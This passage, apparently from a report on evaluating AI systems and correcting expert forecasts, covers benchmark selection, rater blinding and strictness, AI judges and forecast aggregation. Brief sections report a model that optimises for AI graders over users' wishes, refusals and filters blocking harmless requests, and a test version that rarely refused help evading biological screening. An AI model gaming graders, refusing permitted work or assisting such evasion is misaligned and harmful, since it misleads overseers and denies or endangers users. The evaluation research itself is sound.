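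The professionals who supplied GDPval's tasks chose which pieces of work to submit, so the tasks weren't a random sample. The 220 tasks in the set that other professionals graded covered 14% of the tasks on the government list. They also came with unusually full instructions. When the researchers cut the instructions to less than half their length, OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse, so a GDPval score is weak evidence of how well a model would do jobs in which a worker first has to find out what the client wants.

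Many well-known tests select questions for difficulty. According to the University of Sydney (2026), Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, excluded every question that a leading AI model could answer, which helps explain the low scores when it first came out. *Humanity's First Exam* kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Such tests are good for comparing models and finding weaknesses, but they can't show how often a system fails at ordinary work.

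Selection can also make a test too easy. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks. The paper argues that tests built from images in scientific papers may leave out the ambiguous images and failed experiments that biologists see every day.

None of these projects tested the same system on both a random sample of tasks and a set that panellists had picked. The direction of the bias is fairly easy to predict, but its size is unknown.

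### Setting the comparator and the pass mark

The organisers should tell panellists whom to compare the system with, because otherwise one may choose a leading specialist and another a new graduate. They should also set the pass mark before anyone sees a result, so that nobody can raise it after the system reaches it. Epoch AI did both when it tested models on its own work and asked whether they met its standard for an employee.

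GDPval compared each AI system's work with that of the professional who had written the task. This is a demanding standard, because OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the professionals who applied. The professional also knew exactly what she wanted, while the system had only her instructions. A system that loses to her might still do as well as a typical member of her profession.

AI may also outperform the same comparator on one part of a job but not another. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to choose better questions. A panel that judged only who was the better researcher overall would have missed this difference.

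People should work under the same conditions as the models they are compared with. Since the models in *Humanity's First Exam* had no tools, Kelly and colleagues gave people only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, with no calculator or web search. Four people answered each of the 315 candidate questions, which were supposed to be easy, and 80.3% of the answers were correct. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 mistakes to human error rather than a faulty question. Without that trial, the researchers might have assumed people would get nearly everything right.

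Giving human specialists the same cases as the AI is one of the better-supported steps. MYCIN's developers had set a target of 90% approval, and learned that it was unrealistic only after they did this. There is less direct evidence for fixing the pass mark in advance. It removes an obvious opportunity to change the standard later, but these evaluations don't show how often panels would have changed it.

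### Getting the system's best performance

The software around a model can greatly change its score. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which systems must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software, which let it carry notes forward. With software that also preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9% and cost less to run, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A panel that saw only the first result would have underrated the model by 37 points.

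Better instructions helped in GDPval too. OpenAI's researchers told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and check them for mistakes, and had it choose the best of four attempts. This raised the share of tasks on which graders preferred its work by about five percentage points. The gain was small for a large effort, but it could change the outcome of a close comparison.

Safeguards can lower a system's score by making it refuse questions it could answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When testers counted its refusals as failures, it scored 56%, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. The higher score is a better measure of what the model knows, while the lower score is a better measure of what a member of the public could get from it.

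A panel that evaluates dangerous capabilities needs to test models both with and without their safeguards. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and it warns that the results don't reflect public use. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one of these models with different sets of biological safeguards. With the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The fully protected version had refused them all along, so testing it alone would not have revealed the weakness.

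### Hiding the source

Organisers hide the source of each piece of work because people often rate the same work lower when they think an AI produced it. In GDPval, graders from the relevant occupation saw the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the professional's work. That was in October 2025, and all seven models are now several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems' scores.

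The score also depends on how evaluators count ties. Suppose a system wins 40% of its comparisons with professionals, ties 10% and loses 50%. It wins or ties half the time, even though it loses more often than it wins. If a tie counts as half a win, the system scores 45%, which is below the 50% that would mean equality with the professionals.

The blinding was imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content alone. They note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Rewriting everything in one style would have hidden the source better, but it would also have changed the layout and clarity, which were part of what the graders were judging.

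A panel can check its blinding by asking raters to guess the source of each item. If half of 200 items come from an AI and the raters guess 150 correctly, they may have recognised 100 and guessed at random on the rest. Lower scores for items they believed were AI-written would not prove bias, because a rater who expects AI work to be poor may guess "AI" whenever she sees poor work. A more revealing test would be whether human work that raters mistook for AI work scored lower than equally good human work that they recognised as human.

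### Rating separately

Experts who discuss a system before rating it may all adopt the opinion of the most confident person in the room. The organisers will then mistake their agreement for several independent judgments. Collecting separate ratings before any discussion avoids this problem and shows how much the experts disagree, which can be a lot.

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 AI-written research proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preference for one proposal over another with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, to see whether it was more than personal taste. Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

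After discussion, agreement rose only among judgments in which the researcher felt strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, and each of those figures comes from fewer than 80 comparisons. Across all judgments, agreement after discussion was 49%. To make a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that, even on the resulting 92 pairs, which are the clearest cases, another expert would agree with the label 77% of the time.

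Recordings of the discussions show why the experts disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9%, someone did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct both. But 23% of the disagreements were about facts nobody could check yet, such as how well a technique would work on future systems, and 21% came from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. If a panel disagrees for either of the last two reasons, averaging the scores won't settle the question. Organisers should keep the first ratings, let panellists discuss and revise them, and publish both sets.

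Using several raters can greatly reduce random error. GDPval's graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. If every comparison had a correct answer and graders made mistakes independently, that rate would mean each grader was right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three about 92% of the time. A larger panel doesn't help with mistakes that its members share, such as those caused by a dislike of em dashes.

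Expert panels take a lot of professional time. GDPval collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, and each comparison took more than an hour, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours. SecureBio had to deliver its preliminary findings four days after it got access to GPT-6.2 Astra. Finishing an evaluation the size of GDPval in four days would take about 60 professionals working full time.

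### Using an AI as the judge

An AI judge is much cheaper than an expert panel and can be good enough when there is an answer to check against. *Humanity's First Exam* used one AI to mark answers against a key and a second to review the answers marked wrong. The second AI questioned only 3% of those marks, but this review would not have caught wrong answers that the first AI had accepted.

AI judges are less reliable without an answer key. On TASTE, the best model, Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. These included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Baig and colleagues note were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

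With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points. The labels are also opinions, so a model that disagrees with them may be right. Before the discussion, the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Hall and Myers mention other analyses in which AI's judgment about experiments already beats a human expert baseline. So models may have better judgment than *TASTE* suggests, but a panel can't yet assume that an AI will rate work the way the panel's experts would.

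GDPval's automated grader did better. It agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, while they agreed with one another 71% of the time. But it was based on GPT-5, and it agreed with the human graders less when it judged OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own work. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three AI models that judged GDPval tasks agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time, but this could be because they had the same preferences or because they were right.

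Hiding the source from an AI judge is hard too. *WorkFactory* (2026) instructs its judge never to infer a model's identity from its style, but the style can still influence the judge. Systems may also learn what AI judges rate highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will score well, even when the user wanted something else. This is one user's impression, but it is a good reason to have people regrade a sample of the work an AI judge has graded.

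### Correcting for strict and lenient raters

Some experts score everything lower than others do. A panel can measure this by including human work of known quality, such as diagnoses that a biopsy later confirmed or refuted, or essays that a much larger group has already marked.

Suppose four raters score an AI system's work out of 100, with a pass mark of 70. Without knowing it, they also score several pieces of human work whose true average is 70.

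| Rater | Average for the human work | Strictness | Score for the system | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | −20 | 56 | 76 |
| B | 60 | −10 | 65 | 75 |
| C | 64 | −6 | 72 | 78 |
| D | 74 | +4 | 79 | 75 |
| Average | 62 | −8 | 68 | 76 |

The system passes only on the corrected scores. Nearly all of the spread in the uncorrected scores, which range from 56 to 79, came from differences in how the raters use the scale. Once the panel subtracts each rater's strictness, the scores are within three points of one another. The correction also makes the result depend less on which raters take part. Without D, the uncorrected average would have dropped to 64, while the corrected one would still have been 76.

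A rater may also use only part of the scale. Suppose she gives 40, 50 and 60 to human work worth 50, 70 and 90. Each extra point from her corresponds to two points of quality, so if she gives the system 55, its work is worth 80. Her scores are 20 points too low on average, but adding 20 to the system's score would give only 75. To detect this, the panel needs to rate human work of low, medium and high quality.

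Measuring a rater's strictness by her scores on human work requires enough items. If her score for a single item typically varies by eight points at random, three items will show her strictness to within about five points, and twelve to within about two. This method can't detect a rater who is fair to people and harsh only to machines, which is another reason to hide whether a person or an AI produced each item.

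TASTE gives some indirect evidence that strictness matters. Its 77% agreement estimate often compares scores from different researchers, so a strict rater and a lenient one can seem to disagree about which proposal is better. Agreement with the labels was 83% when a single other researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs had such a researcher. GDPval's method avoids most of the problem, because a grader who ranks two pieces of work side by side is equally strict with both. But rankings show only which piece is better, and a panel may also need to know whether either is good enough.

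The organisers should write down the correction, the rule for ties and the averaging method before the ratings arrive, and then follow them. Otherwise, a chairperson who finds the result surprising can give more weight to whichever rater seems soundest. The main evidence for a fixed rule comes from studies in which formulas combined facts about people more accurately than professionals did. Those studies did not examine panels that rate AI, so the case for this step is good but indirect.

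### Reporting the best, the typical and the worst

Two systems can have the same average score even if one fails rarely at everything and the other always fails at a few things. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get four tries in a row right. A model that answers a question correctly on five of the six tries has a single-try score of 83%. Only five of the 15 ways to pick four of those six tries avoid the mistake, so its consistency score is 33%.

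Suppose two systems answer 24 groups of four related questions, trying each question more than once. The first gets one try wrong in every group. The second makes no mistakes in 23 groups and gets every try wrong in the last.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% | 96% |
| Right at least once in each group | 100% | 96% |
| Right every time in each group | 33% | 96% |

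Someone who can check the answers and try again should prefer the first system, because it can always produce a correct answer eventually. The second is better for someone who can't check, as long as they stop using it for the topic it fails at once they have found it.

Real models are somewhere in between, so the five best in *Humanity's First Exam* scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% when they had to succeed every time. One expert could report that these models can do simple tasks, another that they can't be relied on to do them, and both would be right. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model missed every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

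The 86% can't be compared with a human figure, because each person answered each question only once. People might also do much worse if they had to be right sixteen times in a row, so a panel that requires consistency from an AI should measure it in people too.

The report should also say how bad the failures were, because a win rate alone counts every loss the same. OpenAI had other professionals review GPT-5's losses in GDPval. They called about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and roughly another quarter unfit for use. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but not as good as the human's. In 23% of the ratings, the second professional thought GPT-5's work was better.

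### How costs should move the pass mark

When a panel tests for a dangerous capability, it can miss one that exists or raise a false alarm about one that doesn't. Call the cost of a miss *M* and the cost of a false alarm *F*. If the panel thinks the chance that the capability exists is *p*, it should raise the alarm when

p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should act whenever the chance that the system has the capability is above one in 21, or about 5%. Waiting until the capability seems more likely than not would be right only if the two mistakes were equally bad.

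The same reasoning gives a cut-off score. Suppose dangerous systems average 70 on a test and harmless ones average 50, both with a standard deviation of 10, and the two kinds are equally common. If both mistakes cost the same, the best cut-off is halfway between, at 60. If not, it is

60 − 5 × ln(M/F),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the 5 comes from the spread of the scores. When *M* is 20 times *F*, the cut-off falls to 45. The table counts a false alarm as one unit of cost and a miss as 20.

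| Alarm at a score of | Dangerous systems missed (of 100) | Harmless systems flagged (of 100) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | 16 | 336 |
| 45 | 0.6 | 69 | 81 |

The lower cut-off does much less damage overall, even though it flags most of the harmless systems. If only one system in ten were dangerous, there would be many more false alarms for each danger caught, and the best cut-off would be 56. For a hospital choosing a diagnostic system, where a high score means the system is good, the worse mistake is to pass a poor one. If good and poor systems are equally common, and passing a poor one is again 20 times as bad as rejecting a good one, the hospital should raise its pass mark from 60 to 75.

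False alarms also do harm. When Anthropic released Fable 5 again with a stricter cybersecurity filter, the filter flagged more harmless programming requests and sent them to a weaker model. Fable 5's score on a software benchmark fell by about ten points, according to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. A panel that ignores this harm could justify flagging everything. The ratio of 20 is invented, and no experiment can supply the right one, because it depends partly on how much people value safety and useful software. The people responsible for the decision should choose the ratio before they see the score, rather than let each rater privately decide how cautious to be.

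Underrating does the most damage in this kind of test. If the panel sets its alarm threshold at 45 but its members score every system ten points too low, they will miss nearly seven of every 100 dangerous systems, about eleven times as many as they intended.

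## How to use and correct expert forecasts of AI

A panel that knows its members score AI systems ten points too low can add ten points. Experts' forecasts of AI test scores have often been too low as well, but the right correction is harder to estimate. A panel can measure its raters' strictness on as many pieces of work as it likes, while forecasters may wait years for each result, and several results may have the same cause.

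### Whether past errors justify a correction

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the AI experts' forecasts implied only a 0.2% chance of all four AI results, if the results were unrelated:

0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.002.

If one cause, such as a general improvement in language models, was behind all four results, the chance of getting them all could have been as high as 8.6%. It couldn't have been higher, because four results together can't be more likely than the least likely of them.

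Neither figure is the chance that the experts were unbiased. Even four results that each have a 50% chance will all happen only about 6% of the time. A fairer test is how much better another explanation fits the results. One such explanation is that the experts were biased and each result really had a 50% chance. Suppose someone had given this explanation a 10% chance beforehand.

| | Unrelated results | One cause |
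|---|---|---|
| Chance of all four if the experts' figures were right | 0.2% | 8.6% |
| Chance of all four if each really had a 50% chance | 6.25% | 50% |
| How many times better the bias explains the results | 31 | 6 |
| Chance that the experts were biased | 78% | 39% |
| Corrected value of a new 25% forecast | 44% | 35% |

The same record is strong evidence of bias in one column and modest evidence in the other. Its actual strength is between the two, probably nearer the right-hand column, because the four scores tend to rise together.

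Four results are also far too few to show how large a correction should be. All four events happened, so the correction that fits them best would raise every forecast to 100%. By contrast, *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes exercises in which people answer hundreds of practice questions in a few hours. Someone might learn that she is right only 65% of the time when she feels 80% sure, and start saying 65%.

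The direction of the error can change too. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, compared earlier forecasts of energy costs with the actual costs in 2019. Experts and statistical models both underestimated progress in almost all technologies. But the 2022 tournament's hydrogen forecasts were too optimistic, so correcting them for excessive caution would have made them worse.

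Forecasters may also have corrected themselves already. AI Digest's participants were almost exactly right about FrontierMath in 2025, so raising their forecast would have made it less accurate. One sensible precaution is to publish both the original and corrected forecasts, so readers can see how much the correction matters. Bright Line Watch, a project that surveys political scientists about US democracy, does this in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which lists the experts' median forecasts beside a version corrected for their past pessimism.

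### Starting from a trend

Organisers can show experts the current trend and ask for reasons to depart from it, instead of correcting their forecasts afterwards. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament could not beat a rule that continued the trend. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, models that did something similar also beat experts on energy costs, with median forecasts closer to the actual cost for five of six technologies. The researchers warn that the technologies were related and the comparison covered at most ten years, so it doesn't show that models always beat experts.

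Fye (2013) examined nine features of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones.

Chess provides an early example from AI. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in a 1995 textbook and extended the line. It reached Kasparov's level in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat him. Simon and Newell had been wrong by 29 years, but they were forecasting a decade ahead with hardly any data, while Russell and Norvig were looking only two years ahead.

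A benchmark's trend is a poor guide once scores near the ceiling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within two years of release. A measure with no ceiling, such as the time horizon, avoids this problem, but its trend can still break if AI speeds up research or developers run short of money or chips.

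Choosing the curve also takes judgment. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements to a forecasting model moved its median date for full automation of coding by roughly three to five years. These improvements changed the forecasters' views more than new evidence did.

Experts sometimes reject a trend because of how it sounds. The energy researcher Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs within ten years, even though solar power costs have already fallen that fast. Organisers should ask experts who depart from a trend for a specific reason. If the trend points to 95% on a benchmark and an expert expects 85%, "the answer key is wrong on 12% of the questions" is a much stronger reason than "95% sounds too high", because a system that answered everything correctly would then score only about 88%.

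Domain experts can help judge whether a benchmark measures the skill it is meant to, what will stop people from using a system, and which new ability would be dangerous. A trend in scores can't show these things. For example, a virologist can say which parts of laboratory work a written test leaves out, and a hospital doctor may know that a program will be useless until it can read the hospital's records.

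Forecasters can build such knowledge into a formula. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation must be customised. A formula then turns the ratings into a rate at which costs should fall, so experts don't have to predict costs themselves, which they do badly. When researchers checked the method against the past costs of three solar and wind technologies, its projected ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with the actual costs. Dawes recommended this division of work, in which experts decide what to look for and a formula combines it. It might help with AI too, but the evidence so far comes from energy.

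### Combining many forecasts

Taking the median of many forecasts reduces the effect of a few odd answers. In the 2022 tournament, the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But the median can't remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose ten experts all underestimate a score by 15 points, and each also has a separate random error of about ten points. Their median will have a random error of about four points, but it will still be 15 points too low on average.

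Some methods that work well elsewhere could make this worse. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence agency ran a tournament on forecasting world events, and the Good Judgment Project won it decisively. Collins's *Better forecasting* explains that the project combined many forecasts, gave the best forecasters more weight and "extremised" the result, which means moving the combined probability further from 50%. The idea is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious.

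One way to extremise is to square the odds. A forecast of 80%, or 4 to 1, becomes 16 to 1, or 94%. Squaring the odds lowers the AI experts' 8.6% forecast for an Olympiad gold medal to less than 1%, but AI won gold. Extremising assumes that the combined forecast is on the right side of 50%, and this one wasn't. The tournament's questions were mostly about political events less than a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, so success there is weak evidence about AI forecasts for 2030.

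Experts differ greatly in accuracy, so it makes sense to give the more accurate ones more weight. The magazine Resources reports that when some experts are 90% certain that a value lies in a given range, they are right less than 10% of the time, while others are right about as often as they expect. With AI, there are few past results on which to base the weights, and many come from the same period of rapid progress. Someone who always expects rapid progress would have a good record and get a large weight, which would make the combined forecast worse if progress slowed.

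Accuracy on short-term questions may also not predict accuracy on distant ones. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with how large they thought the long-term risks were, so giving more weight to the more accurate participants would probably not have settled who was right about those risks.

### Asking for the whole range, and asking again

A median can hide a wide range of opinion. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts said at least 81% and another quarter said 30% or less. Across all the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Organisers should therefore ask each expert for a low, a middle and a high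 estimate, and publish the spread of the answers.

These ranges are often too narrow. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, which draws on 16 studies with 169 energy experts, calls overconfidence a persistent problem. If past results are available, organisers can use them to work out how much to widen the ranges. For example, suppose experts are 90% sure that a score will be between 50% and 70%, but their earlier 90% ranges contained the result only half the time. If their errors follow a bell curve, the range should be about 2.4 times as wide, from 36% to 84%.

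Discussion can also help. In *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, experts on New Zealand's bays gave wider ranges after a group workshop. But widening a range does not move its midpoint, so a forecast that is too low stays too low. Near a benchmark's ceiling, the range also has to be lopsided, because a score of 95% can rise by only five points but fall much further.

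Organisers should also repeat their surveys often, because forecasts of AI go out of date quickly. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if the most important changes come in the late 2020s.

Repeated surveys may improve the forecasters too. In Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, experts who had answered only one or two surveys were the most pessimistic and least accurate, and those who had answered ten or more did better. Practice may have helped, or the better forecasters may have been more willing to stay. Asking the same people each time is best, because otherwise the median can move just because optimists joined or pessimists left. LEAP did this over nine months, and the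 share of its experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But frequent surveys can encourage people to overreact to the latest news, as AI Digest's participants did when o3's score came out.

### Test scores, use and effects on society

"When will AI be able to do this job?" could mean when a system first can, when companies start using it, or when it changes employment. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating these separately. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the 69-year gap may be due to the wording of the questions, but full automation also requires people to put the machines to work.

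If forecasters answer separately, organisers can correct one answer without changing the rest. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists about three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Economists' average probability | Median forecast of US growth |
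|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% a year |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% a year |

Weighting each growth forecast by its probability gives about 2.5%, which matches the economists' overall median. If the economists have underrated AI, and rapid progress is three times as likely as they think, the average rises only to about 2.7%. Someone who expects much faster growth therefore has to show that the economists are wrong about what rapid AI progress would do to the economy.

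The economists' disagreements follow the same pattern. Disagreement over the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16.1% of the variation in their growth forecasts for 2030, compared with only 0.3% for disagreement over how far AI would progress. Most of the rest was individual economists' own uncertainty. Asking separate questions can also reveal inconsistent answers. Karger and colleagues excluded 11% to 21% of the economists' forecasts from this analysis as inconsistent, depending on the question, though the curves they fitted to the answers may have caused some of the inconsistencies.

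### Forecasts that depend on a test result

A conditional forecast states what someone would expect if a particular thing happened, and it can stay useful even when the forecaster is wrong about the date. The biosecurity experts expected AI to match virologists on a written test years later than it did, but they also estimated that the risk of a large epidemic would be 1.5% a year if it did. Once o3 reached that level, a government could use this estimate without first correcting the date. The estimate may itself be wrong, and such epidemics are too rare to provide a quick check.

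METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that applied this method to AI research. Eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The study measured progress by growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

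The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Participants then answered again, this time assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap between the groups shrank from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimates.

Neither group changed its forecasts much when it assumed that AI had beaten people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day. Many participants already expected this to happen by 2027, and an expected result can't change forecasts much. Suppose a forecaster gives faster progress a 20% chance and success on RE-Bench an 80% chance. Even if faster progress were impossible without that success, seeing AI succeed would raise her forecast of faster progress only to 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. If she had given success a 25% chance, it could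 have raised her forecast to as much as 80%. Evaluators who want to change minds should therefore choose tests whose results are still in doubt.

The participants' comments also show what experts can add to a score. One pointed out that RE-Bench has a small, fixed set of tasks, so developers might train their systems to do well on it without making them much better at research. Another thought the benchmark didn't test the originality and open-ended planning that would speed up AI research most.

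The two groups disagreed far more about the effects on society. The pilot covered four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed AI progress had become three or ten times as fast, but the gap remained. Superforecasters doubted that faster AI would quickly overcome physical and technical barriers, and they expected people to intervene.

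The medians could easily change in a larger study, because there were so few participants and some seem to have understood the definitions differently. But if the disagreement about society is real, better tests of AI's research ability won't resolve it. Forecasters would also need evidence about the barriers, such as how quickly companies can build power stations and factories when AI does the planning.
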